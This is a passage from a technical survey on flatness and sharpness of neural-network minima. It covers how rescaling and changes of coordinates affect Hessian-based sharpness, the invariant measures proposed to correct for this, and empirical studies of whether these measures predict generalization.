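The strength of this result depends on r, which may be small. In the two-weight network, r and n_min are both 1, so the formula does not guarantee any large eigenvalues, although the result for the largest eigenvalue still applies. If a network with a single output fits N examples exactly under squared loss, its Hessian has rank at most N, however many weights the network has. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, describes a large cluster of eigenvalues at or near zero as a persistent feature of trained networks, even when there are more examples than weights. Eigenvalues that are exactly zero stay zero under rescaling. Tiny nonzero eigenvalues count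 toward r, but making them large requires extreme scaling factors. By the bound in the proof, raising an eigenvalue of 10⁻⁶ above 100 requires a β of more than 10,000.

The ball measure fails because rescaling can shrink a layer until the ball around the weights contains a point where the whole layer is zero. Choosing α = ε/‖θ₁‖ gives the first layer a norm of ε, so setting its weights to zero is a move of length ε. With those weights at zero, the network gives the same output for every input, so its loss is at least that of the best constant prediction. Every minimum that fits better than a constant therefore has a rescaled copy whose sharpness reflects the full difference between its loss and that of the best constant prediction. The argument also covers the full-space box of Keskar and colleagues, since the "+1" in its width lets every weight move by at least ε.

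Dinh and colleagues could not show a similar failure for the random-subspace version, because a random subspace generally contains no move that sets a layer to zero. But this version still changes under rescaling. If the weights of the two-weight network can move only along the diagonal, with a and b changing by equal amounts, the largest loss within a distance of 0.1 is 0.011 at (1, 1), 0.26 at (10, 0.1) and 25 at (100, 0.01).

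### Which symmetries matter

Permutations do not cause this problem. Reordering neurons only reorders the list of weights, so it preserves all distances and carries the ball around one setting onto the ball around the other. The same chain-rule argument as for rescaling, which *Neural Mechanics* (2020) works out for differentiable symmetries in general, shows what happens to the Hessian. If a symmetry acts on the weights as a matrix G, then

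Gᵀ·H(Gθ)·G = H(θ)

When G is orthogonal, meaning it preserves lengths and angles, the two Hessians have the same eigenvalues. *Ridge Rider* (2020) uses the orthogonality of permutations to show that networks with interchangeable neurons have repeated eigenvalues. Sign flips in tanh networks and rotations of a transformer's residual stream are also orthogonal, so they leave the largest eigenvalue, the trace and the ball measure unchanged.

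Neither rescaling nor most symmetries of attention are orthogonal transformations. Multiplying a head's query weights by c and dividing its key weights by c transforms the Hessian in the same way as rescaling. The sharpness of a transformer therefore depends on how scale is divided between the query and key weights, even if the transformer has no ReLU neurons.

### Changing the coordinates

Dinh and colleagues give a separate argument that needs no symmetry at all. Suppose θ = g(η), where η stands for the new coordinates. Differentiating the loss L(g(η)) twice gives one term with the Hessian of L and another with its gradient. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the Hessian in the new coordinates is

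H_η = Jᵀ·H·J

where J is the matrix of first derivatives of g. Any invertible matrix can serve as J, so a suitable choice of coordinates can make a minimum as sharp or as flat as desired, provided its Hessian is not zero. Even a common change of units, as *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) points out, can set the trace to any positive value without altering the ratios between eigenvalues.

Changing coordinates can also remove a difference in flatness. In the coordinates (w, s), the loss of the two-weight network depends only on the slope w. Its Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and 0 at every perfect fit, so the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are equally flat.

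Rescaling a network gives different parameters for the same function, whereas a change of coordinates can also reverse which of two different functions has the flatter minimum. Dinh and colleagues do this with a map that stretches or compresses the space inside a small ball around one minimum and leaves the space outside unchanged. They change the space locally because a uniform change of units would affect all minima alike. By applying such maps around several minima, they can change how the minima rank by largest eigenvalue.

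Such a map is artificial, but some reparameterizations with similar effects are in common use. Weight normalization replaces a neuron's weight vector w by a length s and a direction vector v:

w = s·v/‖v‖

Only the direction of v affects the function, so v can have any positive length. Moving the tip of v sideways by a small distance δ turns w through an angle of about δ/‖v‖. If v becomes ten times longer, the same step turns w a tenth as far, and the curvature with respect to v falls by a factor of 100. Rescaling v can therefore make any nonzero curvature in v at a minimum arbitrarily large or small without changing the function.

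Batch normalization similarly makes a network's output independent of the length of a neuron's incoming weights, and all six networks in Keskar and colleagues' large-batch study used it. In that study, small-batch training ended 3 to 10 times farther from the starting point than large-batch training. If the small-batch weights also ended up longer, that alone would have lowered the curvature. The box in the sharpness measure compensates only partly, because its width barely depends on the size of weights much smaller than 1. Some of the measured difference in sharpness could therefore come from a difference in weight length.

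Dinh and colleagues suspect that the original argument for flat minima went wrong in moving from probabilities to geometry. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber define overfitting through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and has the same value in all coordinates. They then approximate it using boxes aligned with the weight axes, and the size of a box depends on the coordinates.

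### What the result rules out

A sharp minimum can generalize well, because any network that generalizes well and has a nonzero Hessian can be rescaled to be arbitrarily sharp without changing its test error. Comparing the raw sharpness of two networks cannot by itself establish which one computes the simpler function, since rescaling one of them could reverse the result.

It does less damage to the converse claim, that sufficiently flat minima generalize well. For a network with one hidden layer, let T₁ and T₂ be the parts of the trace that come from the incoming and outgoing weights. After rescaling the whole layer by α, the trace is

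T₁/α² + α²T₂

which is never less than 2√(T₁T₂). In the two-weight network this minimum is 2, and (1, 1) attains it. Rescaling can therefore sharpen a minimum without limit but can flatten it only so far, and a network that generalizes badly need not have a very flat copy. The coordinate argument is what undermines this second claim. What counts as "sufficiently flat" has no meaning until someone fixes the coordinates or a metric.

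Neither argument shows that training ever reaches the sharp copies. In *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) rescaled a trained network by a factor of 5.9 and then kept training it. Its sharpness jumped and soon fell back. If training usually settles on similar scales, raw sharpness could still correlate with generalization among trained networks.

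Recent evidence suggests that sharpness tracks generalization only when the training method stays the same. In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, 64 times each with SGD, Adam and Muon. At a fixed learning rate, sharpness, measured by the largest Hessian eigenvalue, correlated with the gap between training and validation accuracy within each optimizer, with coefficients from 0.27 for Adam to 0.49 for SGD. Sharpness also differed substantially between optimizers, but without a matching difference in the gap, which Čović and colleagues attribute largely to scale. When the learning rate decreased during training, as it normally does in practice, they did not find the correlation even within an optimizer.

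Miyagawa notes that where a correlation does appear, it is still unclear whether it comes from the raw geometry of the weights or from the geometry that remains after the symmetries are removed.

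## Flatness measures that do not change under rescaling

Because rescaling can sharpen a minimum without changing the function, researchers have looked for definitions of flatness that give rescaled copies of a network the same value. Josz (2025) writes in *On the geometry of flat minima* that there is "no commonly agreed upon definition of flatness", and that it is currently meaningless to call a minimum of an overparameterized ReLU network flat. The proposed definitions differ in how they measure the size of a change to the weights. Some measure it relative to the weights themselves, some with a metric fixed in advance, some by its effect on the network's outputs, and some by distance in the quotient space.

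### Changes relative to the size of the weights

At (10, 0.1), a change of 0.1 is 1% of the incoming weight but 100% of the outgoing one. Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues proposed in 2021, limits the relative size of a change instead of its absolute size. Apart from an average over samples of the data, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, write it as

S(θ) = max of L(θ + δ) − L(θ) over all δ with Σᵢ (δᵢ/θᵢ)² ≤ ρ²

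where ρ is the largest relative change allowed. Rescaling multiplies each weight θᵢ by some positive number dᵢ. If the change δᵢ grows by the same factor, the ratio δᵢ/θᵢ stays the same, and the changed weights are a rescaled copy of the old changed weights, with the same loss. Every change at one setting therefore has an equally large partner at the other, and the two maxima agree.

In the two-weight network, let a grow by a fraction u and b by a fraction v. On the curve of perfect fits the loss becomes ½((1 + u)(1 + v) − 1)², which no longer contains a or b. With ρ = 0.1 it can reach 0.0107, at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) alike. The Hessian changes accordingly. Multiplying its rows and columns by the weights gives

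[ a²b²  ab ; ab  a²b² ] = [ 1  1 ; 1  1 ]

with eigenvalues 0 and 2 at every perfect fit.

The correction treats zero as a special value, because a weight of exactly zero cannot move under the constraint, however steeply the loss would rise if it did. Changing the unit of a weight does not affect the corrected measure, but other changes of coordinates can. In the coordinates (w, s), the setting (1, 1) becomes (1, 0), and the same calculation gives a largest eigenvalue of 1 instead of 2.

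The relative Hessian also works only for symmetries that multiply each weight separately. For example, suppose a toy attention head has query weights (1, 0) and key weights (1, 0), its score is their dot product, and the loss is half the squared difference between the score and 1. The largest eigenvalue of the relative Hessian is 2. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees, to about (0.71, 0.71), leaves the score at 1 but lowers the eigenvalue to 1. Raw sharpness is 2 in both cases because a rotation preserves lengths, so the correction for rescaling removes the invariance to rotation that raw sharpness had.

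Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019), in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, work with whole layers. For layer l with weights w_l, they multiply the curvature by the squared norm:

κ_l = ‖w_l‖²·λ_max(H_l)

Here H_l is the Hessian with respect to that layer's weights alone. A second version uses the trace in place of λ_max, and both are now usually called relative flatness. If the layer's weights are multiplied by c and other layers compensate, the squared norm is multiplied by c² and the curvature is divided by c², so κ_l does not change. Petzka and colleagues checked this on trained image classifiers by rescaling layers by random factors between 5 and 25. Despite the paper's title, the measure is invariant under rescaling but not under general changes of coordinates.

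The product κ is no longer purely a measure of flatness, because it also depends on the norm of the weights. In linear regression with squared loss, the Hessian does not depend on the weights, so κ reduces to a constant times ‖w‖², the ridge penalty, and differs between two solutions only if their norms differ.

Rescaling single neurons still changes κ. Suppose two neurons with one incoming and one outgoing weight each fit the target 2 at x = 1, and all four weights are 1. For the incoming layer, the trace version of κ is

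(a₁² + a₂²)(b₁² + b₂²) = 4

If the first neuron's incoming weight becomes 10 and its outgoing weight 0.1, the product rises to 102.01. In an appendix, Petzka and colleagues repair this with a separate value for each neuron j,

wⱼᵀHⱼwⱼ

where wⱼ holds the neuron's weights in the layer and Hⱼ is the matching block of the Hessian. Their sum is 2 in the example, before and after. The proof is short: rescaling by a diagonal matrix D turns w into Dw and H into D⁻¹HD⁻¹, and the factors cancel.

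This version measures curvature only in the direction that scales all of a neuron's weights by the same factor. When batch normalization follows the neuron, this scaling does not change the network's output (ignoring the small constant in the normalization's denominator). The measure is therefore zero for such neurons whatever their weights, so it is no use for comparing them across networks.

Zhang and colleagues (2021) object that several scale-invariant measures, including relative flatness, are invariant only when whole layers are rescaled. This is true of κ but not of the neuron-wise version. They object to the measure in *Normalized Flat Minima* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2020) on the same grounds. Tsuzuku and colleagues worry instead that dividing out the scale of the weights disconnects flatness from theorems about generalization. They derive their measure from PAC-Bayesian bounds,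 which limit the test error of a network with random noise added to its weights.

A simplified bound shows why the norm should appear at all. It adds the rise in loss that the noise causes to a penalty for weights that are large compared with the noise. For a layer with squared norm N, Hessian trace T and noise variance σ², and leaving out constants, the sum is

½σ²T + N/(2σ²)

The best variance is √(N/T), which gives √(NT), the square root of the trace version of relative flatness. Multiplying by the norm therefore amounts to optimizing the noise level separately for each layer.

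### Curvature divided by a metric

To handle general changes of coordinates, which the methods above do not cover, Kristiadi and colleagues extend the division of curvature by the metric to any number of weights. Let ψ = φ(θ) be the new coordinates and J the matrix of first derivatives of φ.

1. At a minimum, the Hessian H becomes J⁻ᵀHJ⁻¹, where J⁻ᵀ is the transpose of J⁻¹.
2. A small step v becomes Jv. Its squared length vᵀGv has to stay the same, so the metric G becomes J⁻ᵀGJ⁻¹.
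3. The inverse of the new metric is JG⁻¹Jᵀ. Multiplying it by the new Hessian gives JG⁻¹Jᵀ·J⁻ᵀHJ⁻¹ = J(G⁻¹H)J⁻¹.
4. The matrices J(G⁻¹H)J⁻¹ and G⁻¹H have the same eigenvalues, and so the same trace and determinant.

The argument places no condition on G except that it assigns a positive length to every nonzero step. The plain Euclidean metric qualifies, provided it is converted along with everything else. In the coordinates (w, s), the Euclidean metric of (a, b) at a perfect fit is

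G = [ (a² + b²)/4  (a² − b²)/2 ; (a² − b²)/2  a² + b² ]

and the Hessian is [1 0; 0 0]. The eigenvalues of G⁻¹H come out as 0 and a² + b². That is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), exactly as in the original coordinates. The two coordinate systems now agree, but the two equivalent settings still do not.

These measures no longer depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, but they do depend on an arbitrary choice of the metric G. If the Hessian H at a minimum has no zero eigenvalues, setting G equal to H there makes every eigenvalue relative to G equal to 1. Making G 100 times larger near one minimum than near another divides the first minimum's curvature by 100 relative to the second's. Dinh and colleagues reversed flatness rankings by stretching the coordinates around a minimum, and a suitable metric can reverse them without any change of coordinates.

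One sensible restriction is that the metric should respect the network's symmetries. If a symmetry carries θ to gθ and a small step v to Jv, the step should have the same length before and after:

G(gθ) = J⁻ᵀG(θ)J⁻¹

The Hessian at a minimum obeys the same rule, because the symmetry preserves the loss. Steps 3 and 4 therefore apply unchanged, so the eigenvalues of G⁻¹H are equal at θ and gθ. The Euclidean metric obeys the rule for permutations and rotations but not for rescaling. The metric with 1/a² and 1/b² on its diagonal obeys it for rescaling and gives the relative Hessian's eigenvalues, 0 and 2.

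Da Silva and colleagues note that this requirement narrows the choice a great deal without making it unique. They compare what remains to choosing a preconditioner, a matrix that adjusts the size of training steps in different directions. The leftover freedom matters once a measure has to compare different functions. Suppose the correct output in the two-weight network is w instead of 1, so that the loss is ½(ab − w)² and the perfect fits have slope w. Four ways of measuring sharpness all ignore rescaling:

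| How sharpness is measured | Slope w | Slope 1 | Slope 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric with 1/a² and 1/b² on the diagonal | 2w² | 2 | 18 |
| Metric with b² and a² on the diagonal | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Euclidean metric in the coordinates (w, s) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smallest Euclidean sharpness on the orbit | 2w | 2 | 6 |

The function with slope 3 is nine times as sharp as the one with slope 1 by the first measure, three times as sharp by the last, and equally sharp by the other two. The symmetry gives no reason to prefer any of these results.

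The measure in the last row keeps the Euclidean metric instead of choosing a new one, and represents each orbit by its flattest setting. For linear networks with one weight per layer, *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) shows that each connected valley of perfect fits has exactly one flattest point, where all the weights have the same magnitude. The sharpness there grows roughly in proportion to depth. For a slope of 1, it is 2 with two layers and 10 with ten layers, up to a constant that depends on the data. The value therefore depends on the architecture, even when the function is the same.

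### A metric from the network's outputs

A less arbitrary ruler is the effect of a step on the network's predictions. For a classifier that gives label y the probability p(y|x; θ) on input x, the Fisher information matrix is

F(θ) = E[ ∇log p(y|x; θ) ∇log p(y|x; θ)ᵀ ]

The average in the Fisher matrix F is over inputs x and over labels y drawn from the network's own predictions. A small parameter step v changes those predictions by about ½vᵀFv, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Symmetries leave predictions unchanged, so vᵀFv stays the same when any smooth symmetry of the network, including an unidentified one, is applied to both the parameters and the step.

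Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima*, use the Fisher information matrix F as the metric and define sharpness as tr(F⁻¹H). They justify this choice with Čencov's theorem, under which the Fisher metric is the only metric on a space of probability distributions that is invariant under sufficient statistics (summaries of the data that lose nothing relevant to the model). However, the theorem does not determine the distribution of inputs, and F depends on the inputs.

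More seriously, F usually has no inverse. A step along a continuous symmetry changes no predictions, so its Fisher length is zero. Each active hidden neuron in a ReLU network contributes one such direction, and more data cannot remove it. The amount of data also limits the rank of F. With N training inputs and C classes, F has at most N(C − 1) nonzero eigenvalues, often far fewer than the network has weights. Kristiadi and colleagues conclude that the Fisher matrix is not a valid metric on the weights of overparameterized networks. Ahmed and colleagues assume in their proofs that F is positive definite near every minimum, but this cannot hold for the ReLU networks they train.

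In the two-weight network, with squared loss read as Gaussian error of variance 1, the Fisher matrix at the training input is

F = [ b²  ab ; ab  a² ]

Its determinant is zero everywhere. At a perfect fit it is also identical to the Hessian.

Jang, Lee and colleagues, in *A Reparametrization-Invariant Sharpness Measure Based on Information Geometry*, get around the missing inverse with the pseudo-inverse F†, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the others at zero. They replace the Hessian by the gradients of the losses ℓᵢ on single training examples:

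IGS(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇ℓᵢᵀ F† ∇ℓᵢ

This expression does not depend on the coordinates, although the pseudo-inverse F† does. A step that changes no prediction cannot change the loss on any example, so each gradient has the form ∇ℓᵢ = Fu for some step u. The corresponding term is then uᵀFF†Fu = uᵀFu, the squared Fisher length of u, which is the same in all coordinates. The same reasoning covers symmetries, and Jang and colleagues prove invariance under any smooth, locally invertible transformation of the weights that preserves the function.

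In a heavily overparameterized network this invariance comes at a high price. Suppose the gradients of the network's outputs on different training examples are linearly independent, so that small changes to the weights could adjust each prediction separately. Kristiadi and colleagues describe this as the usual situation in practice. Take first a single example with two classes, an output z and probability p for the correct label. The loss gradient is −(1 − p)∇z and the Fisher matrix is p(1 − p)∇z∇zᵀ, so ∇z cancels and the measure equals (1 − p)/p. With many examples and independent gradients these terms simply add up:

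IGS = Σᵢ (1/pᵢ − 1)

Any two networks that assign the same probabilities to the training labels then get the same value, even if their outputs differ on other inputs. The condition can hold only if the network has at least N(C − 1) weights, so it fails for small networks trained on large datasets.

Dividing the Hessian by the Fisher matrix has the same problem. At an exact fit under squared loss, the two matrices are equal, so every nonzero eigenvalue of F†H is 1 and its trace is just the number of independent directions that affect the training outputs. In the two-weight network, the trace is 1 at every perfect fit.

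The Fisher–Rao norm, θᵀFθ, needs no inverse. It resembles the neuron-wise measure wⱼᵀHⱼwⱼ, with F in place of the Hessian, and the same cancellation makes it invariant under rescaling. It equals 4 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). But it treats the weight vector as a displacement from the origin, whose location depends on the coordinates, and in the coordinates (w, s) it equals 1. Jang and colleagues tested several measures under one of the nonlinear coordinate changes from Dinh and colleagues. The trace of the Hessian, the Fisher–Rao norm and two rescaling-invariant measures, including relative flatness, all changed substantially, while their own measure did not.

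Most practical work uses damping instead of the pseudo-inverse, adding a small multiple of the identity, λI, to the Fisher matrix before inverting it. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that the sum no longer measures only changes in the predictions. The added term is the Euclidean metric in whatever coordinates the programmer uses, so it brings back the dependence on rescaling.

Ahmed and colleagues compute such a damped version, using only the diagonal entries of both matrices:

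Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ/(Fᵢᵢ + λ)

In the two-weight network with λ = 0.01, this gives 1.98 at (1, 1) and 1.50 at (10, 0.1). With a smaller λ, the same drop occurs at a more extreme rescaling. For λ = 10⁻⁶, the value falls from 2 to 1.50 at (1000, 0.001). When Ahmed and colleagues rescaled the layers of a trained network, their measure changed much less than the trace of the Hessian but did not stay constant. They attribute this to the diagonal estimate of the Fisher matrix. However, rescaling changes Hᵢᵢ and Fᵢᵢ by the same factor, so without damping their ratio would stay fixed apart from sampling noise.

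Their results on MNIST suggest that damping can completely outweigh the Fisher entries in the denominator. The trace of the Hessian ranges from 0.4 to 176 in these runs, yet the corrected measure is about 500 times the trace in nearly every run. The formula produces a constant ratio like this when the damping is a fixed number much larger than the Fisher entries. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the proportionality to a Fisher matrix that is about equally large in all directions. Either way, the corrected measure ranked these networks almost exactly as the uncorrected one did.

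### Flatness on the quotient space

One can also define flatness on the quotient space, where rescaled copies of a network are a single point, instead of looking for a formula in which the rescaling factors cancel. Rangamani, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) do this in *A Scale Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Network Minima*. They choose a metric for the quotient space and measure flatness by the spectral norm of the Hessian there, which at a minimum is its largest eigenvalue. They estimate it with a variant of the power method, which finds a matrix's largest eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix.

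The calculation uses the ordinary weights. At each setting of the weights, steps along the orbit are called vertical, and steps perpendicular to them under a symmetry-respecting metric are called horizontal. Horizontal steps represent steps in the quotient space. In the two-weight network with the metric 1/a² and 1/b², the vertical direction is (a, −b) and the horizontal direction is (a, b), which raises both weights by the same percentage. Dropping the vertical direction removes the zero eigenvalue and leaves the eigenvalue of 2.

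Da Silva and colleagues extend the approach to attention and replace straight steps with geodesics, the equivalent of straight lines when the measure of length varies from point to point. Geodesic sharpness is the largest rise in loss at the end of any geodesic that starts horizontally with a speed of at most ρ and runs for one unit of time. For the two-weight network, the relevant curves are (a·eᵗ, b·eᵗ), and replacing them with straight lines gives adaptive sharpness. With ρ = 0.1, the loss reaches 0.0115 along the curves, compared with 0.0107 for adaptive sharpness. Each value is the same at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

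For attention, the metric has to respect every invertible matrix A that can pass between the query weights W_Q and the key weights W_K. One that does assigns a change Δ in the query weights the squared length

tr( (W_QᵀW_Q)⁻¹ ΔᵀΔ )

and treats the key weights in the same way. When A multiplies both W_Q and Δ, it cancels inside the trace. With a single query weight the expression is Δ²/W_Q², the squared relative change, so this is the matrix version of adaptive sharpness. It requires the columns of W_Q to be linearly independent, since otherwise the inverse does not exist. When no exact formula for the geodesics is available, da Silva and colleagues approximate them to second order. Their method needs only gradients, which are much cheaper than the Hessian that Rangamani and colleagues use.

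Miyagawa gives a definition for any smooth group of symmetries, as the trace of the Hessian on the quotient space. For squared loss at an exact fit to n examples, the trace has a simple form:

Flat = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

The gradients and their lengths are defined on the quotient space. Flatness then means that the outputs on the training inputs change little when the network changes. The size of this response still depends on the metric. In the two-weight network, the squared gradient length is 2 if distance is measured by relative change in the weights and 1 if it is measured by change in slope. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, an extra curvature term remains, so the formula does not hold.

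Permutations cause a separate problem at weights where two neurons are identical. Swapping the neurons leaves these weights unchanged, and the quotient space is not smooth there. Miyagawa's definition covers only regular weights, which exclude such points. Dong and Cheng likewise exclude inactive neurons, neurons whose incoming weights point in the same direction, and any other linear dependence among the neurons' outputs or their derivatives.

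Dong and Cheng also propose deriving the metric from the network's outputs on the training sample instead of choosing it by hand. The Fisher matrix is singular for two reasons, and the quotient removes only the first, which is the symmetry directions. The second is that there can be too few training outputs. With m ReLU neurons, d inputs and a single output, the quotient space has md dimensions, but a metric derived from n training outputs can give positive length to at most n independent directions. In an overparameterized network with n smaller than md, some nonzero steps therefore still have length zero.

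*Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* handles the symmetry directions of attention by using the Euclidean metric of the weights to pick out the horizontal directions, which are orthogonal to them. This choice of metric doesn't affect the Fisher length of a change in the function, because adding a vertical step, one along a symmetry direction, never changes that length. The metric only determines which change of the weights represents the change in the function.

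The table covers exact versions of the measures unless otherwise noted. *All smooth* means that the value does not change under any smooth change of coordinates, provided the metric is converted to the new coordinates rather than recomputed there with its old formula.

| Measure | Symmetries covered | Coordinate changes covered | Extra structure needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive sharpness | permutation, sign flips, rescaling of neurons | a separate unit for each weight | a zero point for each weight; a radius |
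| Relative flatness by layer | permutation, rescaling of whole layers | one unit per layer | a zero point; a division into layers |
| Relative flatness by neuron | permutation, rescaling of neurons | linear changes within a neuron's weights | a zero point; a grouping by neuron |
| Eigenvalues of G⁻¹H | those that G respects | all smooth | the metric G |
| Smallest sharpness on the orbit | all in the chosen group | rotations and shifts | the Euclidean metric |
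| Fisher–Rao norm | all linear ones, including those of attention | linear | a zero point; inputs; predicted probabilities |
| IGS, with pseudo-inverse | all smooth ones | all smooth | labeled data; predicted probabilities |
| Damped diagonal Fisher sharpness | permutation; rescaling only approximately | shifts, reordering and sign changes | a damping constant; inputs; predicted probabilities |
| Largest curvature on the quotient | rescaling | all smooth | a metric that respects rescaling |
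| Geodesic sharpness | rescaling and the invertible matrices of attention | all smooth | a metric that respects both; a radius |
| Quotient flatness | any smooth group, at regular weights | all smooth | a metric on the quotient space |

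## Whether the corrected flatness measures predict generalization

A corrected flatness measure gives equivalent weights the same value, but that value may still be unrelated to how well a network performs on new data. Researchers test this by training many networks and comparing their flatness with their test performance.

Most of them report Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which considers every pair of networks and checks whether the sharper one generalizes worse:

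τ = (pairs where it does − pairs where it does not) / all pairs

The flat-minimum hypothesis predicts a τ near 1. A τ of zero means no relation, and a negative τ means sharper networks tend to generalize better. At τ = 0.5, the sharper network does worse in 75% of pairs. Some studies measure generalization by test error and others by the generalization gap, the difference between test and training performance.

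### Adaptive sharpness on larger models

Early results for adaptive sharpness, which limits the relative change in each weight, were encouraging but came from small image datasets. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested it on larger models, mostly transformers. The paper distinguishes a strong hypothesis, that sharpness and generalization are highly correlated, from a weak one, that the flattest models generalize well even if some sharp ones do too.

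They compared only networks with the same architecture and training set. Among 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet with different regularization, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. They also tested fine-tuned versions of two pretrained models, CLIP (an image model, adapted to ImageNet) and BERT (a language model, adapted to MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another). Sharpness correlated more strongly with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalization. In several cases the sharper models did better on out-of-distribution data, which differ systematically from the training data. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) also reports that flatter CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet consistently did worse on such data. All these results are correlational.

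Confidence complicates such comparisons because it can change a classifier's adaptive sharpness without changing its answers. Once a classifier labels every training example correctly, scaling up its outputs makes it more confident and shrinks its adaptive sharpness toward zero, because the curvature of the loss falls. With two classes and probability p for the correct label, the curvature with respect to the output is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.0099 at p = 0.99 to 0.0001 at p = 0.9999. Andriushchenko and colleagues also measured sharpness after scaling all outputs to a standard spread, but the correlation for the vision transformers was still near zero or negative.

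### Correcting for attention

Da Silva and colleagues attribute the weak results on transformers to the symmetries of attention, most of which adaptive sharpness does not account for. They compared adaptive sharpness with geodesic sharpness under two metrics that respect those symmetries. The relative metric measures a change in the query weights relative to the query weights themselves, and the mixed metric scales the change by the size of the key weights.

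Each row of the table compares networks of one architecture trained on one task. The values are τ with the generalization gap. Diagonal networks are linear models in which each input has its own pair of weights. Here they had to learn a rule in which 90% of the coefficients are zero.

| Networks | Adaptive | Geodesic, relative metric | Geodesic, mixed metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 diagonal networks, synthetic data | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |
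| 72 CLIP models, ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| 35 BERT models, MNLI | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

Geodesic sharpness gives the stronger correlation in every row. Only the CLIP and BERT rows test the explanation based on attention, because diagonal networks have no attention layers. The BERT result is the least certain. If sharpness and generalization were unrelated, τ for 35 independent models would have a standard deviation of about 0.12, so 0.38 is unlikely to be chance, but 0.28 is less clear.

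A bigger problem for the flat-minimum hypothesis is that the sign of the correlation between flatness and generalization changes across datasets. Flatter models generalize better on MNLI, but sharper ones do on ImageNet and the synthetic data. Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the measure's use as a predictor until someone can explain the difference.

A diagonal network with two inputs shows how the sign can depend on the task:

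f(x) = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂

Suppose the two slopes are w₁ = a₁b₁ and w₂ = a₂b₂, and the network is trained on a single example, x = (1, 1) with correct output 1. Every network with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits it exactly. The largest eigenvalue of the relative Hessian, the small-radius version of adaptive sharpness, is 2(w₁² + w₂²). Among these networks, it is lowest, at 1, when both slopes are ½, and it is 2 when the slopes are 1 and 0. The flattest network generalizes perfectly if the correct rule is to average the two inputs, but if the rule is to use only the first input, the sharper network with slopes 1 and 0 does. Most coefficients in the synthetic task are zero, as in the second case, which may explain its negative correlation.

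### Regularized networks that are sharper and more accurate

*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) compared regularized networks with unregularized ones. The regularizers were weight decay, data augmentation (random rotations and crops of the training images) and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which lowers the worst loss within a small distance of the current weights. Training with each method used the same ten sets of initial weights and the same ten data orders.

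The table gives averages for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy is test accuracy plus the reported gap. A higher relative flatness means a sharper minimum, despite the measure's name.

| Training method | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | Relative flatness | Fisher–Rao norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 72.0% | 100% | 35 | 0.03 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 100% | 60 | 0.07 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 100% | 75 | 0.11 |
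| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 100% | 89 | 0.13 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 99.0% | 2,903 | 3.94 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 97.7% | 4,971 | 5.57 |

The flattest networks are the least accurate, which contradicts even the weak hypothesis. Uncorrected attention symmetries cannot explain this, since ResNet18 has no attention.

The networks' confidence in their predictions could account for much of the jump in the last two rows. The unregularized networks reached a training loss of about 0.0001, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9999 for the correct label. The augmented networks still misclassify some training images, so their predictions are probably less confident and their curvature larger. But the order is the same among the four methods that reach 100% training accuracy, though their sharpness differs much less.

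The pattern has exceptions. On CIFAR-100, weight decay raised relative flatness from 32 to 137 while accuracy fell from 53.0% to 52.1%. On TinyImageNet, a larger set of images, SAM alone made the networks slightly flatter by the Fisher–Rao norm and raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7%. On CIFAR-10, a tenfold increase in SAM's search radius reduced accuracy to 62.9%, although the Fisher–Rao norm was higher than at any other radius tested.

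Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness reflects the complexity of the learned function, including how tightly its decision boundary must fit between the classes. They trained small networks to separate two rings of points and moved the rings closer together. Both measures rose as the gap narrowed, even though every network classified all training and test points correctly. The networks may also have been less confident when the gap was narrower, because the number of training passes was fixed.

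In another experiment they randomized some or all of the CIFAR-10 training labels. Relative flatness rose from 34 with correct labels to 47 with all labels random. The increase fits their explanation, but by this measure a network that memorized random labels is still about a hundred times flatter than the best classifier in the table. The Fisher–Rao norm rose far more, from 0.03 to 283. But they computed it from loss gradients on the original labels, which networks trained on random labels often get wrong, so much of the rise may come from those errors.

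Pooling different training methods can also hide or reverse a trend. Across 240 runs of each of two architectures, unregularized networks with smaller generalization gaps tended to be flatter, while networks trained with augmentation and SAM showed no such trend. Regularization changed both sharpness and accuracy in runs with matched starting points, but this does not establish that one causes the other. Mason-Williams and colleagues say that the causal relationship "remains unresolved".

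### Measures that use more of the spectrum

The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian describes one direction, and a few large eigenvalues can dominate the trace. Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, propose instead to count the directions with substantial curvature. If the eigenvalues are hᵢ and λ is the strength of weight decay, their soft rank is

Σᵢ hᵢ/(hᵢ + λ)

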